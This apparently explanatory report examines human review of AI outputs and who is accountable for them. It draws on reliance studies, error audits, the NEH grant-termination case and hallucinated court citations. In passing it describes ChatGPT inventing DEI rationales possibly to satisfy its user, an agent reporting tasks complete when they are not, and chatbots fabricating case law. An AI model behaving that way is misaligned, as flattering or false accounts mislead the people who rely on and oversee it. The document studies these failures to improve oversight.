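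Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people use a company document to answer staff questions, with suggestions from a model that sometimes hallucinated. Depending on the design, participants read the document first, used highlighting, or wrote their own answer before seeing the model's. These steps improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A form that records a reviewer's independent judgement should therefore also record which answer the reviewer is adopting and why.

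A colleague or a model can argue against the proposed answer. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of 113 papers on decisions with language models, describes an experiment in which a model acting as devil's advocate helped groups decide more accurately when it challenged an AI's recommendation. When it mainly challenged the majority's opinion, it had little effect on how well groups used AI advice. Another study in the review found that arguments for each possible answer made people rely less on wrong explanations, though the model often struggled to argue accurately. An invented objection could mislead a reviewer, so objections need checking too.

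General warnings about AI may not change how people use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which a warning lowered people's trust in AI but did not stop specific false claims from influencing their reasoning. In a separate study with 77 participants, people who relied too heavily on a misinformed model often skipped the initial reading of the task and pasted in whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less read the task closely and worked through the material in detail. A manager can observe these habits more easily than measure trust.

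### Measuring whether the review works

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. Suppose a benefits office adds 20 false statements to summaries over three months and an officer catches 12. Her catch rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she found 30 real errors in the same period, a 60% catch rate would suggest there were about 50 and she missed about 20.

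That estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Litvak had to discard his first set because models found the errors too easily, and he produced harder ones partly by deleting text. In Lijo's experiment, the checking model caught 89% of figures that belonged to another company but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. An office should base its planted errors on mistakes it has actually found, including omissions. It must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remain before anyone uses the summary to make a real decision.

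Random audits find errors that nobody thought to plant as tests. A second person takes a random sample of approved outputs and checks them fully against their sources, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The sample needs to include outputs that no software flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows why, using a simulation of the US food assistance programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by also reviewing other cases in the ordinary way. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. A gap remained because the AI could never flag some kinds of error. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, such as reviewers correcting 80% of the real errors in the cases they review.

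Audits can also justify checking less. The cheap model in Lijo's experiment made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate was reasonably certain to be below 2.1%. At the costs he had assumed, checking every figure was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the office in that scenario could have stopped doing so. It would still have needed to audit a few briefs in case the model or the work changed.

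### A worked review of one decision

The care company can check a summary more thoroughly when an error in it would do more harm. If it can estimate that harm in money, it can use the cost rule from the previous section to decide how much checking to do.

| Use of the summary | Harm if it is wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A mock note for a training course | None | Occasional audit |
| An order of paint for the third floor | Some wasted money | Compare the quantities with the report |
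| Moving twelve residents | Possible deaths | Check every fact the move depends on, with a second person |

For the move, the review could go as follows:

1. The assistant saves the prompt, the model's name and version, the date, the full output and the inspector's report. In the briefing note, she labels the summary as a model's work.
2. Before opening the note, the manager writes down what must be true for the move to be safe. Her list includes working fire doors, a lift that fits a wheelchair, call bells in the bedrooms and enough staff at night.
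3. The assistant splits the summary into single claims and sets them beside the list. The summary covers the doors, the lift and the staff, but doesn't mention call bells.
4. For every item on the list, the assistant finds the passage in the inspector's report and copies it with its page number. Page 31 contradicts the summary about the doors. The report says nothing about call bells, so she marks that item as unknown.
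5. The manager telephones the building, because the report may be out of date. The caretaker confirms that the new doors have not arrived and tests the call bells while she waits.
6. A colleague receives the report and the list, but not the summary or the manager's conclusion. He answers the same questions, and they go back to the source wherever their answers differ.
7. The manager leaves the residents where they are until the new doors pass a test. She records the decision, the evidence for each item and anything still uncertain, then signs it. Her signature means something only if she has the authority and time to refuse the move.
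8. The assistant adds the false sentence to the company's record of errors, where it can serve as a model for planted errors and help to set the size of the next audit.

The whole review might take two hours of staff time, which would be too much for the paint order but is a small part of the work of moving twelve frail people. If time ran short, the manager could skip the colleague's separate review and keep the telephone call, because a second reading of the same report can't show whether anyone has replaced the doors since the inspection.

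## When is a named person really accountable?

Because the manager signed the room allocation, the families know whom to ask if the move goes wrong. But her signature doesn't settle whether she would deserve the blame, or whether a court would make her pay damages.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Suppose the manager had moved the twelve residents to the third floor and a fire had killed one of them. The model's false sentence would have helped cause the death, because she would not have ordered the move without it. The assistant's pasting and the manager's order would have helped cause it too.

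Blame depends on what each person knew and could have done. The assistant deserves some, because she passed on a summary she had not checked. If she had also told the manager that the inspector had confirmed the doors by telephone, the manager might deserve very little blame.

Someone is legally liable if a court can punish them or order them to pay. Courts often make an employer pay for an employee's carelessness, so the care company could be liable even if its directors did nothing wrong.

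Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), adds that the explanation is given to a forum, such as a court, a committee of MPs or a company's board. The forum can question the person and pass judgement. An accountable person isn't necessarily to blame, since the forum may conclude that she acted well. The chief constable of West Midlands Police had to account for a Copilot search that somebody else had made and he learned about months later.

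### Too little blame, or blame for the wrong person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm some machines do. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control its behaviour. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither could have foreseen or prevented.

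The argument that unpredictable errors leave nobody accountable is weaker for a model that drafts text. Nobody can predict which summary will contain a false sentence, but anyone who has read the provider's warning knows that some will. A manager who knows this and still doesn't check a summary against its source has chosen to take the risk. Accountability is harder to assign for agents, because an agent can act before anyone reads its output, but somebody still decided how much access to give it.

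Someone can also be accountable when no one is to blame. Maximilian Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, either before or after it happens. The manager could promise the families that she will explain any move, however the company reached the decision. But her promise is of little use if she can't find out how the company reached it.

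Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut, and much of the blame fell on them. An agent that reports "All tasks complete" when it has only issued its commands can mislead a manager in the same way.

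Almost anyone can use Elish's idea as an excuse. Even an official who ignored clear warnings may claim that the system misled him, so it matters what he could have known and done at the time.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for adequate human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. First, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it ("tracking"). Second, at least one person involved must understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it ("tracing"). A system may meet neither condition if its only check is a clerk who clicks "approve" 300 times a day. One weakness of tracking is that people's reasons conflict, and it isn't obvious whose should count.

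In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight assigned to them. He also found that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable and shift responsibility from agencies and suppliers to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and let the public review the plan before going ahead.

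One reply is that a claimant still needs a person to hear her appeal, and that reviewers do catch errors when they open the source. Green's proposal is compatible with both points, since he objects mainly to assuming that oversight works. An office that tests its reviewers with planted errors would have some of the evidence he asks for. But public review of every tool would be slow, and an office that uses a model only to draft letters could reasonably ask for a lighter review.

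### What an accountable person needs

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that people deserve blame only for what they could control and could have known. To control a decision based on a model's output, a person needs the authority to refuse, the competence to judge the matter and enough time. To know what she is deciding, she has to know that a model was involved and be able to see the evidence. Bovens's forum also needs a record to tell whether to believe her account.

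| Condition | A question for the care company |
|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Has the manager ever stopped a move, and did her decision stand? |
| Knowledge of the model's role | Does the briefing note label the summary as a model's work? |
| Access to the evidence | Can she open the inspector's report? |
| Competence | Does she know what a failed fire door means for someone in a wheelchair? |
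| Time | How many minutes does she have for each decision? |
| Record | Could an outsider work out who saw what, and when? |

If one condition is missing, the others may matter little. A manager with the report, the training and enough time still isn't in control if head office will overrule her. But a missing condition doesn't always excuse her. If she never asks where a summary came from, her ignorance is partly her own fault, and if she agreed to approve 300 moves a day, so is her lack of time.

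### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

An American court case shows what happens when the person named on a decision doesn't meet several of these conditions. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Experts and staff normally assess each application, a council advises on it, and the agency's chair decides. The agency had almost never ended a grant early, but in April 2025 it ended more than 1,400, worth over $100 million, within three days. Judge Colleen McMahon explained how this happened in an opinion of 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

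President Trump had ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. The agency's staff rated their grants' connection to DEI as low, medium, high or "N/A". On 12 March 2025 its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration.

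Fox searched for more grants to end among those staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know what ChatGPT took it to mean. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

ChatGPT labelled a whaling museum's plan to display a full-size skeleton as DEI because the exhibition would be "inclusive". It also applied the label to the repair of a house from Albany's Dutch colonial period and to a series of talks about Chinese American veterans, but not to a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. For a history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes, it summarised the project and added "#DEI" without giving any link to diversity.

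The answer about plastics is a hallucination in the sense used here, because it states a connection as fact when the description doesn't support it. Others are defensible, given how loosely the question was worded ("relate at all"). McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred what Fox wanted and invented reasons to satisfy him. That is plausible, because developers train models to give answers that people like, but she was speculating and nobody had tested it.

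Fox copied the answers into a "DEI Rationale" column in the spreadsheets of grants to be ended, and sent the spreadsheets to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the answers. On 31 March Fox told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and preferred him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

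McDonald objected the next day, writing that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project when the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But in the same email he told Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from email addresses outside the agency. McDonald had only allowed them to use his name. One version of the notice asked recipients to email him with urgent questions.

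ChatGPT probably didn't change the outcome much. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh had already sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from President Biden's term, noting that the remaining money could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate", and only about 40 of the Biden-era grants survived. DOGE applied the DEI label to 1,057 of the grants it ended and ended the rest without it. ChatGPT seems mainly to have supplied reasons for cuts DOGE already wanted, much as the references in Deloitte's reports may have come after the conclusions.

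### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the grant holders on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because DOGE chose grants to end based on the views it thought they expressed and their association with the previous president. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE also chose them based on race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. And DOGE had no legal authority to end the agency's grants.

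These grounds would hold even if every ChatGPT classification had been accurate, because DOGE would still have been punishing a viewpoint and using a power that Congress had never given it. The judge wrote that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", since the label itself marked a grant for termination. She did not bar agencies from using AI to review grants. The case is therefore a useful precedent on who is accountable for a model's output, though a poor one on hallucinations.

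The government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and added that any lawyer caught citing invented cases could say the same. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant for which Fox had read ChatGPT's DEI rationale, disagreed with it and kept the funding.

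She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from acting on them, but awarded no damages. The agency had begun to restore grants by the end of June, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In mid-November, the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, still listed the appeal as under consideration on its case page, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, so a higher court could still overturn the ruling.

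### Who was accountable for the terminations?

McDonald's name was on the notices, but Fox had prepared the list. The conditions look very different for each of them:

| Condition | McDonald | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | In law, but DOGE overruled him | In practice, but not in law |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT's role | No | Yes |
| Access to the evidence | He led the agency that held the applications | He relied on short descriptions |
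| Competence | He recognised rationales that made no sense | He had no experience of humanities grants |
| Time | DOGE wanted a plan by the next morning | He and Cavanaugh set the pace |
| Record | Others wrote and sent the notices in his name | ChatGPT's answers survived, but some messages did not |

Spending five minutes on each of the 1,477 grants on DOGE's lists would have taken McDonald about 123 hours, or three working weeks. He still noticed some of the bad rationales, without knowing where they came from, but he had no power to make DOGE act on his objections. If someone had told him about ChatGPT, he would have had a better argument, since he testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the job, but DOGE would probably have rejected that argument too.

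The government maintained throughout the case that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider". The government needed this to be true because the law gave authority over grants to the agency's chair. But McDonald couldn't explain why some grants had survived and similar ones had not, and McMahon called his name "a fig leaf".

McDonald fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone only in part. Angry scholars turned to him over DOGE's notices, though he had not written the notices and had argued against some of them. But he had let DOGE use his name, which he could have refused even if he couldn't stop the terminations. He might have lost his job if he had refused, but DOGE would have lacked the one signature that made the notices look lawful.

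The case also shows the problem with the tracking condition. DOGE's process responded closely to Fox's reasons, but it treated work on minority and tribal communities as grounds for termination, even though Congress had told the agency to support such work. Tracing is also a problem, because Fox used ChatGPT's answers without knowing how it interpreted the most important word in his question.

The grant holders could establish all this only because a record existed and the judge forced the government to hand it over. In July 2025, before the grant holders had seen any internal documents, the judge found they had not shown that DOGE had probably exceeded its authority. The government then produced 27 documents as its official record, which contained nothing about generative AI. In December the judge ruled that the record was incomplete. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, and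 the officials had to testify under oath. On that evidence, she found that DOGE had been "calling the shots".

Some evidence was gone by then because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The judge refused to penalise the government for the lost messages, since the grant holders had won without them and had not proved that anyone meant to hide evidence. In a closer case, the missing messages might have changed the outcome.

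In Bovens's terms, Fox and Cavanaugh had to explain themselves, and a forum judged what they had done. Personal consequences were harder to find, because the grant holders had sued the two men in their official capacities. The order therefore binds the government and affects the men only through their reputations. The scholars got their legal remedy from the institution after a year, and some had already taken leave from their jobs to do the work.

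### Would Oregon's test have prevented it?

The State of Oregon published its standard for human review in June 2026, a month after the ruling. It requires a responsible individual to confirm that an output is correct, suitable and something they will stand behind. Before release, the reviewer should honestly be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Each use of AI must also have written requirements for what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval.

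This is close to Kiener's idea of making oneself answerable, and McDonald could not honestly have said it about rationales he thought were irrational. Fox perhaps could have, since he testified that ChatGPT was right to label a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust as DEI. Willingness to take the blame is therefore not enough, because the least informed reviewer may be the most willing. Oregon's requirements to confirm the facts and to decide in advance who is fit to review are better safeguards.

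Of the conditions above, Oregon's standard is strongest on authority and evidence. The reviewer must approve the release, which implies that she can withhold approval, and a well-designed system should give her citations and traceable sources. The standard doesn't cover how much time she needs or what happens to her if she refuses. A log of reviews is optional, and for many uses an existing step, such as signing a document, is enough. This saves paperwork on routine letters, but in the grants case an existing signature concealed who had decided.

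Oregon also lets reviewers check only a sample of repetitive work, such as text that software has read from scanned pages. Each of a thousand one-line classifications could end somebody's research, even though the work may look just as repetitive. An Oregon agency would presumably have to treat such classification as a higher-risk use. The state requires more detailed review and concrete safeguards for those uses, but leaves the details to be decided case by case.

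### The school in Minab

Far less is known about who decided what in the US-Israeli war on Iran, where one strike in 2026 killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

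Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nobody has established that a model hallucinated, and an outdated record would be a different kind of error.

Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether most of the conditions were met. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people may have shared the work or checked targets weeks earlier. The families would need to know who approved this target, what that person had seen, how long they had to decide and whether they could have refused. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

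### Does accountability make people more careful?

Organisations name an accountable person partly because they expect that person to check more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

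The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how far pilots had to account for their performance in a simulator, and found that it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experiment required, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it may just mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may add little, and the same could be true of doctors.

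*Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (2000), another experiment by the same group, found that two people monitoring the system together were as likely as one person alone to follow wrong advice or overlook what the automation had missed. A second reviewer may still help if he works separately and from the source, like the manager's colleague in the earlier example.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that most kinds don't reliably improve thinking. People think most self-critically when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people decided than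 in the result.

People who know what their audience wants tend to give it that answer, and people who learn about the audience only after deciding put their effort into defending the decision. McDonald's situation was nearly the opposite of the ideal, because his audience had made its views plain and wanted speed more than accuracy.

The distinction between process and outcome matters for AI because most outputs are right. If 1% of summaries contain a serious error, a manager who approves them all unread will be right 99 times out of 100. A company that asks questions only after something goes wrong will miss almost all of her careless approvals. It would learn more by asking whether she opened the report. Lerner and Tetlock also describe evidence that people held accountable only for outcomes become more committed to choices that are already failing.

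But people should still be accountable for outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for method helped people share knowledge, and combining the two kinds kept some of the benefits of each. Forecasters learned how their predictions turned out, whereas a manager who approves an AI summary may never discover that it was wrong. Accountability for outcomes would probably help her only if the company audited her approvals and told her the results.

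If an organisation checks only the process, people can learn to perform it without thinking. A manager could open page 31 for three seconds just so the log shows that she opened it. Planted errors would expose this, because she would miss them.

### When the reviewer gets the blame

The prospect of blame can also make employees hide that they used AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected to be judged less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and people did judge AI users that way. An assistant who fears this has a reason to remove the AI label from a summary before she passes it on. Her manager then doesn't know that the summary came from AI, and needs to know that to be accountable for the decision. Punishing people merely for using a permitted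 tool could therefore make decisions less safe.

The risk of blame can also push reviewers to accept the model's output. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in imagined malpractice cases. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual care and gave standard care instead gained no similar protection.

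In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a problem on a scan. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. That seems reasonable, since the flag was right and the radiologist had a warning. But a radiologist has to decide before he knows whether a flag is right. If he expects more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for missing something along with the AI, deferring to the AI is safer for him, even where his own judgement is better.

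Both studies used imagined cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Still, the results suggest that an organisation can make automation bias worse by making someone personally answerable. A hospital could reduce the pressure on doctors to accept the AI's advice by reviewing a sample of decisions to accept it as strictly as decisions to overrule it, and judging both on the evidence the doctor had at the time.

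## Has personal liability stopped false citations in court?

Courts offer a good test of whether naming an accountable person prevents errors. A lawyer signs each filing and can face a public penalty for getting it wrong, and lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before language models existed. A lawyer also meets most of the conditions in the previous section, because she can refuse to sign, knows how to read a judgment, and can look up the cases she cites. Of those conditions, the one she is most likely to lack is enough time.

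The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two of the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel punished them for defending the cases as well as for failing to check them. By June 2026 other courts had cited his ruling more than 260 times, so lawyers have had plenty of warning.

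### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began the main public list of such cases in April 2025. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The May count comes from the database. The others come from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

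Charlotin lists a decision if it discusses AI use more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes exceptions for some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed AI use. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of penalties. It also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. According to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), the details of how he collects cases are not openly documented.

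The quarterly counts for 2026 fall, but the latest ones are probably incomplete. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. That total of 1,390 leaves about 940 cases from earlier years, although the list held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026, and the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. A 16% increase would bring the third quarter level with the second.

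The fall in the fourth quarter is harder to explain by late additions alone, because at the current pace the quarter would end at about 200 cases. Some of the fall is probably real. But Charlotin told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that keeping up the list was "starting to feel a bit too much", so he may also be adding fewer cases. A British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee shows no such slowdown. It had 76 confirmed and suspected cases on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 on 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

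### Why a rising count doesn't show rising carelessness

Even a perfect count of decisions would not show how often people who use AI file false citations, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. Suppose people use AI to help write 5,000 of a court's filings in one year, and 50 of those contain invented cases. Two years later they use it for 30,000 filings, and 150 contain invented cases. The number of bad filings has tripled, but the rate among AI-assisted filings has halved, from 1% to 0.5%.

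Use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimate with filings from Charlotin's database and filings written before ChatGPT.

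A study of federal courts, *Pro Se Automation*, estimated that over 18% of complaints in 2026 contained AI-generated text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the evidence for the accuracy of the study's detector did not include legal text.

Detection has improved too. Lawyers now know to look up their opponents' citations, and Bloomberg Law reports that they have learned to ask to be reimbursed for it. One Illinois firm and its partner had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. Such awards encourage lawyers to report false citations they might once have ignored, which raises the count even if nobody has become more careless.

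Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves. They accounted for 885 of the database's 1,492 US entries when Vaquill counted them in October. These people have no law licence to lose, and judges often let them off with a warning. *The New Pro Se* found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it.

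Some people who represent themselves lose more than a lawyer would. In May 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed a woman's claims against a police officer, partly to penalize her for inventing legal authorities. The lawyers in *Mata* at least had training and access to some legal research tools, but many people without lawyers can't afford a commercial database and don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

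### Which lawyers courts catch

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she found that half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of cases and defendants in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

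Small firms may not be more careless than large ones. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, but she doesn't compare their share of the cases with their share of all filings. Her explanation is still plausible. A solo lawyer has nobody else to check a brief, and illness or a family crisis can leave too little time to check it alone.

Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days. He may have filed all four documents before any judge had penalised him, so his cases don't prove that penalties fail.

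### How courts divided responsibility in 2026

In New Mexico, only the lawyer who signed the brief was blamed for its false contents. He was appealing a man's murder conviction and gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His brief then described police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. He said he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate. One of the state's Supreme Court judges asked him whether he watched the news. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the court fined him $5,000 in September, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board.

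Responsibility is harder to divide when several lawyers work on a document. American lawyers who appear in court outside their own state often work with a local lawyer, who also answers for the filing. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

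Sparing him rewarded his honesty. He had less time than the others, but lack of time is a reason to ask for an extension or refuse to file. A Florida judge was stricter in a similar case in 2025. He fined the lawyer who had used AI $1,000 and the local lawyer, who had signed without checking, $500.

Courts usually rely on each side to find the other's mistakes, but that safeguard weakens if both sides use the same kind of tool. In June 2026, Amir reported in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* that a judge had removed lawyers after discovering that both sides were using AI to argue. Removal is a heavier penalty than most fines, but it also leaves clients looking for new lawyers.

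Lawyers who use a specialist tool, not its provider, remain responsible for errors in their filings. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the publisher of Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit federal appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". As described earlier, researchers had already measured substantial error rates in such tools.

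A lawyer may face discipline for false citations whether or not anyone used AI. On 4 December the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal that cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer could not explain them and denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court referred her for possible discipline without deciding where the cases came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). She had to check the citations either way, so the referral avoided a difficult investigation into the source of the error.

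Law firms can sometimes avoid blame for false citations if they have an AI policy and train their staff. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The head of its AI subcommittee filed quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm, whereas in *Mata* the firm shared the penalty. Sparing firms that take these precautions encourages firms to write policies, but in this case neither the policy nor the training prevented the false quotations.

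How lawyers respond after someone finds the error also affects the penalty. The Fifth Circuit appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that she would probably have faced a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the problem faced serious consequences much less often. Those lawyers may also have made smaller mistakes, but judges' explanations suggest that honesty matters. Leniency for honesty encourages lawyers to correct errors more than it encourages them to check citations before filing.

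### What happened to the clients

Fines usually go to the court or the other side, so they don't help the client. In New Mexico, a public defender took over the pending murder appeal in September. The client kept his chance to appeal but has to rely on a lawyer new to the case. The Nebraska court removed the citations to invented cases and the arguments that rested on them, so the client lost part of the appeal.

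NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure case, *LeTennier*, in which a homeowner's lawyer cited 23 fake cases in several appeal filings, many of them after the other side had pointed out the problem. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $5,000 and upheld every ruling his client had challenged. The client might have lost even with real citations, but he had relied on a brief that could not help him.

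A Utah appeals court ordered a more direct remedy in 2025. An unlicensed clerk had used ChatGPT to draft a petition, and the firm's lawyers did not check it. The court ordered the lawyers to refund the client's fees for the petition, pay the other side's costs and give $1,000 to a legal charity. A refund can't recover a lost argument, but it makes the lawyer accountable to the client.

### False citations in judges' orders

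A false citation does more damage when a judge adopts it. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that relied on apparently fake cases. Belanger (2025) reports in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that the trial judge's order seems to have been the first known ruling in favour of someone who relied on AI-generated citations. The other side, the judge and anyone who helped to prepare the order could all have looked the cases up.

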